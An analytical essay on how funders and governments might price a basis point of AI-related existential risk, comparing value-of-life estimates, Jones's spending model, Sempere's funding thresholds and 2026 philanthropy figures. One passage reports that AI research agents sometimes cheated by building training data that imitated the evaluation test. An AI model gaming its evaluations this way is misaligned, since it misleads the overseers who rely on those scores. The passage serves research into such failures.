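Ranking programmes by output gives the right order only if the last two factors don't differ enough to reverse it. The trojan prize scores 390 QARYs per $1 million and undergraduate stipends score 340, so the order would change if a stipend student's research were 15% more likely to affect real systems than research from the prize. The social, however, would stay ahead of hiring scientists unless its QARYs were more than 170 times less useful than theirs. An output measure can therefore support a ranking when the gaps are huge and the estimates of output are sound. The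 social's lead is huge, but the estimate of its output isn't sound.

Researchers have best measured how spending affects research output when AI systems do the research. In one experiment, Anthropic had AI agents look for ways to close the performance gap between a baseline model and one trained on correct labels. The agents closed 97% of the gap after 800 hours of work, at a cost of about $18,000. This price is unusually clear for a research result, but it applies to a single well-defined task on one dataset.

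Evidence on adoption is thinner. A company can test a new method on a model it is developing, as Anthropic's researchers have done. Such a test can show that the company could use the method, but to credit a grant with the result, a funder also needs to know whether the company would have found something equally good without the grant. Nobody has measured the effect of adoption on the probability of catastrophe because, as noted in the first section, there is only one world to observe.

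### How well people and models compare proposals

A funder that can't measure the later links has to judge them from the proposal. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) studied how much experienced researchers agree on such judgements and whether AI models can match them. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 135 proposals for empirical safety research. Ten researchers with six months to four years of AI safety experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

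Before discussion, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Discussion didn't improve overall agreement, which was 49% afterwards. It rose to 68% only for judgements in which a researcher reported strong confidence, and those made up less than a fifth of the total.

Baig and colleagues built their benchmark from the clearest cases, 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had judged with strong confidence and scored at least two points apart. They estimate that another researcher would agree with the label 77% of the time. This estimate mostly combines scores from different people. On the 50 pairs where a single other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

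The best AI model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time, and the worst about 41%. The margin of error was roughly ten percentage points either way, so almost all the models were indistinguishable from guessing. One cause was that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on this. Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

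Suppose a funder chooses one proposal from each pair, the better proposal averts two units of harm, the worse one averts one, and the expert labels are always right. Choosing at random would avert 1.5 units on average. Following the best model, which is right 60% of the time, would avert 1.6, and following expert judgement, which is right 77% of the time, would avert 1.77. Following the best model therefore achieves a fifth of the possible gain over choosing at random, and following expert judgement achieves a little over half.

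Real funding decisions are probably harder than the benchmark's comparisons. The benchmark leaves out close calls and includes only technical research proposals, so nobody had to compare an experiment with a policy campaign. Low agreement on close calls may not matter much if the proposals are about equally good. But the labels record researchers' preferences, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which preferences were right.

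Other tests of research judgement rely on substitutes for value. *TastyBench* asks models to predict how quickly papers gain citations, a measure its creators suspect is flawed. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gives AI agents a field's literature up to 2025 and compares their proposals with papers published in the field in 2026. Across more than 90,000 proposals, the agents did much better at finding the directions people would pursue than at choosing concrete approaches. However, the research a field publishes may not be the research that would do the most good.

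### Where researchers can measure the result

AI agents do much better when they can test their ideas against a defined measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents to reduce ten known failures in small models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false beliefs) and invented facts. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, proposing training methods, trying them on the model and building on whichever scored best.

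The score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A model that rises from 40% to 70% on a test has closed half of its gap to a perfect score. The agents had to improve on three to five tests for each failure. Chen and colleagues combined the shares of the gap closed on each test with a geometric mean, which multiplies them before taking a root. If a method closes 90% of the gap on two tests and none on a third, the ordinary average is 60%, but the geometric mean is zero. The researchers also rejected methods that significantly harmed general ability and kept one test for each failure hidden from the agents.

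The leading method improved on the hidden test for all ten failures, and selected methods kept their benefit on models up to 4.7 times larger. On deception, according to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap and human researchers closed 20%. The human figures come from 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours to write down an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results. The best agent method was chosen from roughly 150 attempts, so luck raised its score somewhat. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest. Five agents working for 48 hours at about $4 an hour each cost $960, not counting the cost of training the models, while eight hours of a human researcher's time cost $1,200.

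When the agents worked to improve their score on a single test, their gains didn't carry over to other tests. Some also tried to cheat, for example by building training data that imitated the test. The researchers found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs and excluded those runs. Grantees who know that a funder counts only papers or alumni have a similar incentive to raise the count without improving safety, so a funder that uses such proxies should track several and keep some independent check.

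The share of a gap closed works as a unit for comparing two methods aimed at the same failure, but not for comparing methods aimed at different failures. Suppose one grant would close 60% of the deception gap and another, at the same cost, would close 80% of the sycophancy gap. The second is the better buy only if closing the whole sycophancy gap would avert more than three quarters as much harm as closing the whole deception gap. Experiments can measure both percentages, but the funder still has to judge how much harm each failure would do in the systems people use.

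## A threshold from what people would pay

As with the health budget, what people would pay matters when a government is still deciding how much to spend on preventing catastrophes. It then needs to know how much taxpayers would cut their other consumption in exchange for a lower risk of death.

Economists measure this with the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is the amount people would pay for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of the cut. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their risk of dying by one in 10,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. The VSL is then $10 million, although it doesn't measure what any of them would pay to avoid certain death.

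Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, describe two ways to estimate the value of a statistical life. Researchers can ask people what they would pay to reduce their risk of death, or they can look at what people pay for bike helmets and smoke alarms and how much extra workers earn in dangerous jobs. The US Department of Transportation's main estimate for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

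If a catastrophe would kill everyone, each basis point of its probability is a one-in-10,000 risk of death for each person. That is about the size of risk that VSL studies usually ask about. With 340 million Americans and a VSL of $10 million, averting one basis point is worth

340,000,000 × $10,000,000 × 0.0001 = $340 billion

This comes to $1,000 per American, so λ is $340 billion per basis point. That figure covers only Americans. For a country with a fifth of the population and the same VSL, λ would be $68 billion, even though the same cut in risk would protect both countries.

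### The case from ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Shulman and Thornley use this method to argue that the US government should spend far more on preventing catastrophes, even if it cares only about people alive today. Their package includes prototype vaccines, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, measures against nuclear war, and AI safety research. They project that it would cost less than $400 billion over a decade and lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people.

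The figure of ten basis points is a judgement. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine an enormous set of worlds that fit what we know about our own, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in 1,000 of them, which they call a low bar.

Their other inputs are deliberately cautious and lower the value of a basis point from $340 billion to about $65 billion. The table applies them one at a time.

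| Assumption | Value of one basis point to Americans |
| --- | --- |
| All 340 million Americans die, at $10 million per life | $340 billion |
| The population is 330 million | $330 billion |
| Five people in nine die | $183 billion |
| Each life is worth $7 million | $128 billion |
| The benefit comes ten years later, with a discount rate of 7% a year | $65 billion |

At this price, Shulman and Thornley value the package's ten basis points at $646 billion, well above its cost. A VSL of $11.8 million and a discount rate of 3% would raise the value of a basis point to $161 billion. They also think the package would more plausibly avert 50 basis points than ten. With all three changes, the benefits rise from $646 billion to about $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost. Averting 50 basis points instead of ten multiplies the benefits by five, and the VSL and discount rate together multiply them by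 about 2.5.

The package does less well against a health threshold. At $100,000 per QALY, Shulman and Thornley value the ten basis points at about $412 billion, barely more than the $400 billion cost. At the often-cited American threshold of $50,000, the value would be $206 billion and the package as a whole would fail, though they believe many of its parts would still pass.

### A package can pass while its parts fail

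The package costs $40 billion per basis point on average, but a threshold should apply to each part separately. Suppose one part costs $100 billion and averts eight basis points, while the other costs $300 billion and averts two. The first costs $12.5 billion per basis point and the second costs $150 billion. At a threshold of $65 billion, the government should fund only the first, even though the package as a whole passes.

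Shulman and Thornley answer that their main calculation understates the benefits. At their less cautious price of $161 billion per basis point, the second part in this example would pass too. If the whole package returned 20 times its cost, a part would fail only if it were less than a twentieth as cost-effective as the average. But this answer relies on the estimate of 50 basis points, the least certain in the calculation.

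They have firmer evidence for pandemics. They cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and note that pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century. Cutting the annual chance of one from 1% to 0.8% would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures in the package would cost. This argument doesn't depend on forecasting an unprecedented event, but it still evaluates the pandemic measures as a group.

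AI safety has no such record, and it is a small part of the package. Of the roughly $320 billion in costs that Shulman and Thornley itemise, at most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance, and about $300 billion is for biological threats. The result for the whole package is therefore weak evidence about AI safety. At a threshold of $65 billion per basis point, the $10 billion would pass if it averted about 0.15 basis points of risk, but Shulman and Thornley don't estimate its effect separately.

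### Jones's model of how much to spend

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, looks for the best total instead of testing a given package. In this economic model, a typical person divides income between consumption and reducing the risk from AI. At the end of the period, AI either causes extinction or doesn't. The person cares only about their own life and should keep spending on safety until

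u′(c) = −δ′(x)βV

The left side is the satisfaction lost by consuming one dollar less. On the right, −δ′(x) is the fall in the probability of extinction from spending one more dollar, V is the value of the life that would follow, and β discounts that value because it lies in the future. Jones rearranges the condition as

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × v

Here s is the share of income to spend, δ is the risk that remains, v is the value of remaining life as a multiple of a year's consumption, and η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. If a life is valued at $10 million and average American consumption is $56,000 a year, v is about 180. With a risk of 1% and η at 0.01, the right side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%.

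The full model depends on assumptions about how risk responds to spending. In the baseline, the risk is 1% over ten years and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of that reducible part, leaving a risk of 0.75%. Optimal spending in the model is then 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%.

Because nobody knows the right inputs, Jones ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random, including initial risks from 0% to 2% and lives worth $5 million to $15 million. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs and zero in a third of them.

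Spending nothing is best when even the first dollar does too little. Jones's approximate test for this is

ξ × T × W < 1

where ξ is the share of the reducible risk that a year's GDP would remove, T is the number of years in the period, and W is the value of removing all the reducible risk, in years of GDP. The baseline gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so some spending is worthwhile. If the initial risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, the result would be 0.3 and the person should spend nothing. Making the spending five times less effective would also bring the result below 1.

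The factor T in Jones's condition looks like a mistake, because the condition appears to count ten years of spending when calculating the fall in risk but only one year when calculating the cost. In the baseline, removing all the reducible risk is worth 60% of a year's GDP, so removing half is worth 30%, but removing half costs a full year's GDP. The person would pay about $29 trillion to avert 25 basis points of risk, or nearly $1.2 trillion per basis point, but the VSL justifies only $340 billion per basis point.

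With all ten years of cost included, the first dollar in the baseline returns about 42 cents, so the best amount to spend is zero. Spending becomes worthwhile if the initial risk is above about 2.4%. At 5%, one of the median estimates in a survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, the best amount under the corrected condition is about 8% of GDP a year. The simulations use the uncorrected condition, so their averages are probably too high for the risks they assume. The rough figure of 1.8% also falls to about 0.18% of GDP a year for ten years, or about $52 billion a year.

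In slides from August 2025, Jones calls it "straightforward to justify" spending $100 billion, about a third of 1% of GDP. At a threshold of $340 billion per basis point, that spending is justified if it averts at least 0.3 basis points of risk. On the model's baseline curve, the first $100 billion would avert only about 0.12 basis points. But that curve comes from a guess about what an entire year's GDP would achieve, which is weak evidence about the first $100 billion. The field currently spends a tiny fraction of that sum, so it may still have much cheaper options.

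### From small risks to large ones

At a VSL of $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. This is more than American GDP per head, about $85,000. Jones points out that GDP is an annual figure, while the $100,000 protects the rest of a person's life, perhaps 40 years or more. People could spread the payment over 10 or 20 years.

The price of a basis point can't stay constant for larger risks. If it did, avoiding a 10% risk would be worth $1 million per person, or nearly 12 years of GDP per person, and avoiding certain extinction would be worth $3.4 quadrillion, more than a century of American GDP. The price has to fall as the total payment grows, because people can't pay more than they have and each further dollar they give up reduces their well-being by more.

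Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use a model that allows for this. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similar disaster. They suppose that advanced AI takes over economic decisions and makes consumption grow by 30% a year, but may also wipe out humanity. They ask what share of consumption a planner acting for everyone would give up, every year and forever, to have the growth without the risk.

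They do this calculation only for the case where doubling consumption adds the same satisfaction however rich people already are, an assumption that favours taking risks. With a 3% discount rate, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. Even a 1% chance of immediate extinction, followed by a 1% chance 50 years later, would justify giving up at least 10%. If each doubling adds less satisfaction the richer people already are, as most empirical estimates suggest, the planner would give up almost all consumption.

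For a single immediate risk p, Growiec and Prettner's formula reduces to

share of consumption = 1 − e^(−kp)

where k is about 20.8 in the 87.5% case. The table compares this with multiplying up the price of one basis point.

| Risk avoided | Share the planner would give up | Price of one basis point, multiplied up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01% | 0.21% | 0.21% |
| 1% | 19% | 21% |
| 10% | 87.5% | 207% |

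Simple multiplication gives roughly the right answer for risks up to about 1%, but an absurd one at 10%. So, at least in this model, a government can use a constant price per basis point to judge individual grants or a package like Shulman and Thornley's, but not to decide how much the country should spend against a large risk.

Growiec and Prettner compare their percentages with current spending on AI safety, which is close to zero as a share of GDP, and conclude that underinvestment is "colossal". The percentages are what people would pay to remove the risk completely, so they don't support this conclusion on their own. Someone who would pay 87.5% of their income for a cure should still pay nothing for a drug that doesn't work. Jones's model at least includes the effectiveness of spending, though the values are guesses.

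### Whether people value extinction this way

The calculation also assumes that losing everyone is exactly as bad as the sum of the individual deaths. In *Existential AI risk*, a published discussion of Jones's work, Chevalier (2025) doubts that governments' behaviour fits this assumption and uses asteroids as a test. She roughly estimates that the United States spent $3 billion, a generous figure, to lower the ten-year risk of an asteroid wiping out its population by 0.12 basis points. That is about $750,000 per American life, a tenth of the $7.5 million she takes as Jones's benchmark.

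The same figures imply $25 billion per basis point. But paying little for something is only weak evidence of a low willingness to pay, since people pay little even for things they value highly when those things are cheap. Chevalier's inference holds only if more money would have bought protection at the same rate, and she acknowledges that diminishing returns would raise the implied value of a life. She also suggests that the public may struggle to judge very small probabilities.

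Another of her explanations is that protection against extinction helps everyone, so each government has a reason to let others pay. This can keep spending low even if people everywhere would pay a great deal. Shulman and Thornley see the shared benefit as a reason for countries to pay together. On their cautious figures, an intervention that cost $1 trillion and averted ten basis points of risk would be too expensive for the United States alone, but a coalition of countries could share the cost and gain more than it spent.

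### Counting future generations

These American figures give no weight to people who would never be born after extinction. Jones tries adding one future population as large as today's. Each future life counts for twice as much as a living American's, because the average American has already lived about half of theirs. This triples the value of avoiding extinction, which would raise λ from $340 billion to about $1 trillion per basis point. In the baseline, the model's recommended spending rises from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP.

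The method sets no limit on how many future populations to count. Each additional population of the same size, valued in the same way, adds $680 billion per basis point. A thousand of them would make one basis point worth more than 20 years of American GDP. The value placed on the future can therefore affect the threshold far more than the choice between a VSL of $7 million and $16.5 million.

Shulman and Thornley advise people who give great weight to the distant future to count what citizens are willing to pay on behalf of future people. Counting the future in full and then applying the government's ordinary threshold would lead to a level of spending that most citizens would reject. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on projects such as refuges, which would save few people alive today but might let humanity recover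 after a catastrophe.

### A bar that almost everything clears

A price based on willingness to pay can help a government decide whether to fund AI safety. It can also help decide how much to spend, if there is a credible estimate of what the spending achieves. The price is much less useful for choosing between grants. At $340 billion per basis point, Resolution's $160 million grant passes if it lowers the probability of extinction by one in 21 million. A $150,000 grant needs to lower it by only one in 23 billion. Nobody can tell an effect that small from zero, so in practice any grant that seems more likely to help than to harm passes.

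Such a high λ also makes cost almost irrelevant when a funder chooses between versions of a programme. Version B of the earlier evaluation programme averted three more basis points than version A, so it would have the higher net benefit unless it cost at least about $1 trillion more. A foundation that approved everything with a positive net benefit would soon run out of money, so it needs the far lower threshold implied by its budget.

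## A threshold from what a safety budget can buy

To find that lower threshold, a foundation has to work out how cheaply it can reduce risk. Nuño Sempere, a researcher who specialises in rough numerical estimates, tried this in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*. He published the essay in July 2026 but wrote it some years earlier for SoGive, so its figures predate this year's surge in funding.

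### Three meanings of a price per basis point

Sempere distinguishes three ways to price a basis point of existential risk. For simplicity he considers only extinction, so each basis point corresponds to about 800,000 expected deaths.

A funder can price those deaths at what the lives are worth. Sempere suggests $50,000 to $100,000 or more for each year of life. At $100,000 a year, and with 40 years left per person, one basis point is worth $3.2 trillion. A funder can also use the lowest price at which it could save lives elsewhere, which Sempere puts at about $5,000 per life. A basis point is then worth $4 billion, and a project that costs more per basis point does less good per dollar than a health charity, counting only people alive today. A third option is to use what a basis point costs when the funder spends its budget on the best risk projects it can find.

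Only the third should guide a choice among risk projects, as his headphones comparison in the first section illustrated. Suppose a funder has $100 million and two projects that could each absorb all of it, one at $10 million per basis point and the other at $1 billion. Both fall well below the $4 billion threshold, so a funder that approved whatever passed might spend the money on either. The first project would avert 10 basis points of risk and the second 0.1.

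He also collects earlier estimates. Some come from the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as possible with their money, where people replied to a question about how many 2021 dollars avoiding a 0.01% chance of existential catastrophe was worth. The estimates vary widely, largely because people were answering different questions.

| Price per basis point | Where it comes from | Question it answers |
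| --- | --- | --- |
| $100 million to $1 billion | Linch, a forum user, from a gut feeling about the available grants | Which risk projects should funders pay for? |
| $3.5 billion | Khorton, another user, from the cost of saving living people | Does the project beat a health charity? |
| Over $70 billion | Sempere's own earlier answer | Does it beat a health charity if future people count too? |
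| $20 billion | Open Philanthropy, from $200 trillion per "world saved" | Is spending on existential risk better than spending on global development? |

Khorton's figure of $3.5 billion is 7 billion people multiplied by $5,000 each and by 0.0001. One way to get $70 billion is to keep the 0.0001 but value those people at $5,000 for every future year, discounted at 5% a year. Open Philanthropy's price is equivalent to $25,000 per living person, five times what a health charity needs to save a life, so paying it is better than funding the charity only for a funder who also values future generations. Only Linch's range is an attempt at the third kind of price.

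Sempere also mentions a model by the research group Rethink Priorities in which $8 billion to $20 billion buys a 0.6% reduction in existential risk. He converts this to $1.6 million to $4 million per basis point. But 0.6 percentage points is 60 basis points, so the price should be about $133 million to $333 million per basis point, well inside Linch's range. Rethink Priorities meant the numbers as an illustration, so the agreement is not much evidence for either estimate.

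### Reconstructing Sempere's figures

For his lowest threshold, Sempere divides all the money available for reducing existential risk by all the risk. He puts the money at $3 billion to $15 billion and the risk at 7% to 30% over roughly the next century. The extremes give $1 million and $21 million per basis point. Taking $6.7 billion, the middle of the first range on a multiplicative scale, and a risk of 16% gives

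$6.7 billion / 1,600 basis points = $4.2 million per basis point

This matches his median. The $5.4 million he quotes is the mean, which is higher because some combinations pair a lot of money with a small risk. He reasons that funders would be delighted to spend everything they have to bring the risk to zero, so they should be eager to buy any basis point of risk reduction that costs no more than this.

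His second threshold is the price of ordinary technical safety research, which a donor could fund instead of whatever is on offer. He estimates what the whole field has cost and divides by the risk it has averted:

price = people × yearly cost × years worked / basis points averted

Sempere's inputs are 300 to 10,000 people, $70,000 to $150,000 a year each, careers of 3 to 7 years so far, and 1 to 200 basis points averted. Multiplying the geometric means of the first three ranges gives about $810 million. At his median price of $26.7 million per basis point, that spending would have averted about 30 basis points. But the geometric mean of 1 and 200 is only 14, which would give a price of $57 million. The difference probably comes from the shape of the probability distribution he used for that input. His mean price is thousands of times higher than his median because the field has achieved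 almost nothing in some simulated cases.

Sempere sets a ceiling by imagining a "mega Manhattan project" that employs 10 million to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years, at $20,000 to $200,000 a year each, and reduces a risk from 100% to zero. The middle values give a cost of about $32 trillion, or $3.2 billion for each of the 10,000 basis points removed. He would reject any project that costs more per basis point, reasoning that it couldn't solve the problem even if all of humanity worked on it.

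That argument depends on the starting risk of 100%. If the same effort removed a risk of 10%, it would cost $32 billion per basis point, and humanity could still afford it. Sempere also concedes that humanity's spending limit does not logically bind a small donor. Still, $3 billion per basis point is a reasonable cutoff for discarding proposals early, because a small donor should be able to reduce risk more cheaply than a project on that scale does on average.

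### What dividing funds by risk can establish

Dividing total spending by the total risk reduction it buys gives the average price of a basis point of reduction. The budget rule needs the price of the last basis point bought, which will usually be higher because funders run out of cheap opportunities.

The average is still useful, because the true threshold can't be below it. Suppose funders start with the cheapest reductions, spend the whole budget B, and pay λ for the last basis point. They paid no more than λ for any of the others, so they must have bought at least B/λ basis points. They can't have bought more than the whole risk R. So B/λ ≤ R, which means

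λ ≥ B/R

This supports Sempere's advice to fund enthusiastically anything that beats the lowest threshold. But a funder that also rejected everything more expensive could leave most of its money unspent. Dividing the $6.7 billion budget by 1,600 basis points gives a cut-off of about $4.2 million per basis point. Suppose the real opportunities are 100 basis points at $3 million each, another 200 at $12 million each, and plenty more at $40 million each. The whole budget would then buy 400 basis points, and λ would be $40 million. With the $4.2 million cut-off, the funder would spend $300 million and buy only 100 basis points.

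### The calculation with 2026 money

Funders have much more to spend now than when Sempere wrote. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates what 13 funders will give to AI safety in 2026. Its estimates add up to about $1.85 billion, compared with roughly $570 million from the same funders in 2025, although several have no figure for that year. The largest are Coefficient Giving ($1 billion), the OpenAI Foundation ($250 million), the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy ($200 million), and two European organisations, Macroscopic and Astralis (up to $100 million each).

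The total is approximate. It counts some money twice, when one funder gives through another, and Macroscopic's $100 million covers all its causes. Longview's $200 million was a target on a hiring page that Longview has since taken down. By 1 November the OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its AI resilience grants. The total excludes government budgets and AI companies' spending on their own safety teams. Even so, funding has grown. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical safety, security and the growth of the field in 2024, and $352 million in August 2026 alone.

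Sempere's method uses a total sum of money, so yearly giving has to be added up over some period. The table below assumes that giving stays at $1.85 billion a year, with no discounting, and that all the risk in Sempere's range comes from AI. If only half of that risk came from AI, every price in the table would double.

The last row adds possible new wealth. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) cites an estimate that planned stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in philanthropic assets. According to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. Nobody knows how much of this would go to AI safety, so the tenth used in the table is an assumption.

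| Money available | Risk of 7% | Risk of 16% | Risk of 30% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three years of giving ($5.6 billion) | $7.9 million | $3.5 million | $1.9 million |
| Ten years of giving ($18.5 billion) | $26 million | $11.6 million | $6.2 million |
| Ten years plus $37 billion of new wealth | $79 million | $35 million | $19 million |

The first row matters if the danger comes soon, since money that arrives afterwards can't help. Coefficient Giving's head of AI grantmaking thinks transformative AI may arrive within the next few years. The last row depends on share prices. TNW points out that money for independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on what those companies are worth, so a threshold that reflects the budget would rise and fall with the market.

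All nine prices are minimums because they assume the money removes the entire risk, which few people expect. If ten years of giving removed a tenth of a 16% risk, it would buy 160 basis points at an average of $116 million each, and the last one would cost more than that. The $116 million average is close to the bottom of Linch's range. The tenth is a guess, but $116 million is a more realistic starting threshold than $11.6 million because it doesn't assume complete success.

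### Safety research as the benchmark

A benchmark based on actual research depends crucially on how much risk the field has already averted, which nobody has measured. It is therefore less firm than it sounds beside a benchmark based on total funds. Sempere explains his upper limit of 2% by saying that the true figure is definitely below 5%, and his lower limit by saying that the effect is not completely insignificant. SoGive's editors suspect that the field has averted more risk than he allows, with fewer people and much shorter careers, all of which would lower the estimated cost of averting risk. They also suspect that each person costs more, which would raise it.

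The field may even have raised the risk. Sempere notes that people from the rationality community, which overlaps with AI safety, had a part in creating DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose success attracted competitors. Warnings about powerful AI may also have encouraged less scrupulous people to build it. His range of 1 to 200 basis points leaves out the possibility of an increase in risk. If there were a 25% chance that the field had raised the risk by 30 basis points and a 75% chance that it had lowered it by 30, the expected reduction would be 15 basis points, and the price would double to $54 million. If the two were equally likely, the expected reduction would be zero and no benchmark price could be calculated.

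Sempere suggests limiting the benchmark to work with little potential for harm, such as interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. He also considers accepting that some grants may do harm, or arguing that AI now gets so much attention that further safety work can't add much to it. That argument is plausible for new grants, but it doesn't fix the estimate, because the estimated effect is based on the field's past.

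Scale is another difficulty. This year's expected giving of $1.85 billion is more than twice the $810 million estimated from the middle inputs for the field's entire history. To match the benchmark of $26.7 million per basis point, this year's grants would have to avert about 69 basis points, compared with 30 for all earlier spending. Funders who insisted on the old average would probably be unable to spend all their money, although some grants will pay for several years of work and new money may fund better projects than old money did. Sempere anticipated a similar problem, warning that the benchmark would need replacing if a new billionaire funded all the plausible technical research.

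### Revising a threshold while making grants

Calculating the true shadow price requires the full ranked list of proposals, but a funder with that list would not need a threshold. A funder without the list can start with a guess and correct it. Suppose a fund has $40 million for the year and plans to spend $20 million every six months. It starts with a threshold of $12 million per basis point.

| Proposal | Arrives in | Cost | Basis points averted | Cost per basis point |
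| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | first half | $5 million | 0.5 | $10 million |
| B | first half | $6 million | 0.3 | $20 million |
| C | first half | $9 million | 0.3 | $30 million |
| D | first half | $10 million | 0.2 | $50 million |
| E | second half | $12 million | 1.2 | $10 million |
| F | second half | $8 million | 0.4 | $20 million |
| G | second half | $9 million | 0.36 | $25 million |

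In the first half only A passes, which would leave $15 million unspent. The fund therefore raises its threshold to $30 million and also pays for B and C. In the second half E, F and G all pass at $30 million, but together they cost $29 million, so the fund lowers the threshold to just under $25 million, which excludes G. Over the year it averts 2.7 basis points.

A bad first guess does little damage if the fund corrects it quickly. If the fund had seen the whole list in January, it would have skipped C and paid for G, averting 2.76, about 2% more than it did. If it had kept its first guess of $12 million, it would have funded only A and E and averted 1.7.

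An error shared by all the estimates doesn't change which grants pass a threshold based on the budget, because the threshold shifts along with the estimated costs. It can change which grants pass a threshold taken from outside. If the fund overestimated every effect tenfold, a grant that really cost $200 million per basis point would appear to cost $20 million and pass Sempere's benchmark. The fund could also do without basis points. It could ask several people how valuable each proposal is compared with the others, a method Sempere also discusses, and move the threshold up or down on that scale.

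Coefficient Giving has revised a threshold in this way for global health. It requires each dollar to do some multiple of the good done by a dollar given to a reference recipient. In 2023 it raised the multiple to roughly 2,100 because its main funder's assets had fallen and it had found better opportunities. When the assets recovered, it lowered the multiple to about 2,000. In July 2026 it halved the multiple to about 1,000 because it expected much more money in future, though it warned that the money might never arrive. Halving the multiple doubles λ, the amount the foundation will pay for the same amount of good.

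Unspent money is a reason to raise λ only if money limits the funder. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient Giving closed a call for proposals because it lacked the staff to both run the call and search for new projects. Paying more per basis point would not have solved the staff shortage.

### When funders use one another as benchmarks

A funder could avoid this estimation by copying another funder's standard. Sempere first planned to use the Long-Term Future Fund, then one of the best-known funders of AI safety, but decided against it. The fund spent only about an hour on each grant, its returns fell steeply as it grew, and he thought the value of its grants might vary a hundredfold between years. It is an even less stable benchmark now because, according to Manifund, EA Funds closed it in August 2026 and started the Transformative AI Fund in its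 place.

Copying can also leave good projects unfunded. Suppose two foundations each promise to match the other's threshold, and both refuse anything above $10 million per basis point. Both have money left over, and there are good projects at $20 million per basis point, but neither foundation raises its threshold because the other hasn't. Any shared threshold would satisfy their rule, so they keep the one they started with.

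Foundations can also mislead each other by staying silent. Suppose a foundation estimates that a project costs $15 million per basis point, within its limit of $20 million. It then notices that another foundation hasn't funded the project, suspects a hidden flaw, and raises its estimate to $25 million. If the other foundation reasons the same way, both turn the project down, although neither has found a flaw. Sempere has the impression that this sometimes happens among venture capitalists. When people are polled for estimates, he recommends that they each write down a figure and their reasons before seeing anyone else's. Foundations could do the same with grants.

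Funders may hold back even when they have no doubts about a project. Sempere describes two funders who both like project A best, but the first prefers B to C and the second prefers C to B. If the first waits for the second to pay for A, it can spend its own money on B and see both of its favourites funded. (In Sempere's footnote, it funds C, which must be a slip.) The second funder has the same reason to wait, and if both wait, neither pays for A.

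A conditional offer weakens other donors' incentive to wait for someone else to pay. Jaan Tallinn, a major AI safety donor, offered $10 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons, a platform where several funders share evaluators, on condition that others put in $10 million. A donor who held back, hoping Tallinn would pay for everything, risked the round losing Tallinn's money.

### Why $340 billion and $5.4 million can both be right

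In the previous section, the value of American lives gave a price of $340 billion per basis point, which is about 63,000 times Sempere's $5.4 million and nearly 13,000 times his research benchmark.

A $10 million grant that averts 0.2 basis points of extinction risk would cost $50 million per basis point. That reduction is worth $68 billion to Americans, so the US government would serve its citizens very well by paying for it. The grant would also avert 160,000 expected deaths worldwide at about $63 each, far less than a health charity spends per death averted. But a safety funder that could avert risk elsewhere for $26.7 million per basis point should turn the grant down, because the same $10 million would avert 0.37 basis points there. If the estimates are correct, so are all three judgements, because each compares the grant with a different alternative.

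The two prices are much closer in the English health service. In the earlier example, people paid £60,000 for a QALY that the NHS could provide for £13,000, less than five times as much. The NHS spends taxes on behalf of the people who benefit, so its budget has some connection to what they would pay, whereas safety funders are a few rich donors trying to protect everyone.

Valuing a life at the $5,000 a charity needs to save one, instead of $10 million, and counting 8 billion people instead of 340 million, lowers the price from $340 billion to $4 billion, a factor of 85. The remaining factor of about 740, from $4 billion to $5.4 million, is there because the safety budget is small compared with the risk.

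*AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude, or factors of ten) (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) compares Jones's results with an estimate of just over $100 million for global AI safety spending in 2024, and concludes that the United States alone should spend 3,000 to 15,000 times as much. But Coefficient Giving alone committed more than $100 million that year, and the same recommendations are about 160 to 800 times this year's spending of $1.85 billion. They also rest on Jones's model, which probably overstates the spending that its assumed risks justify.

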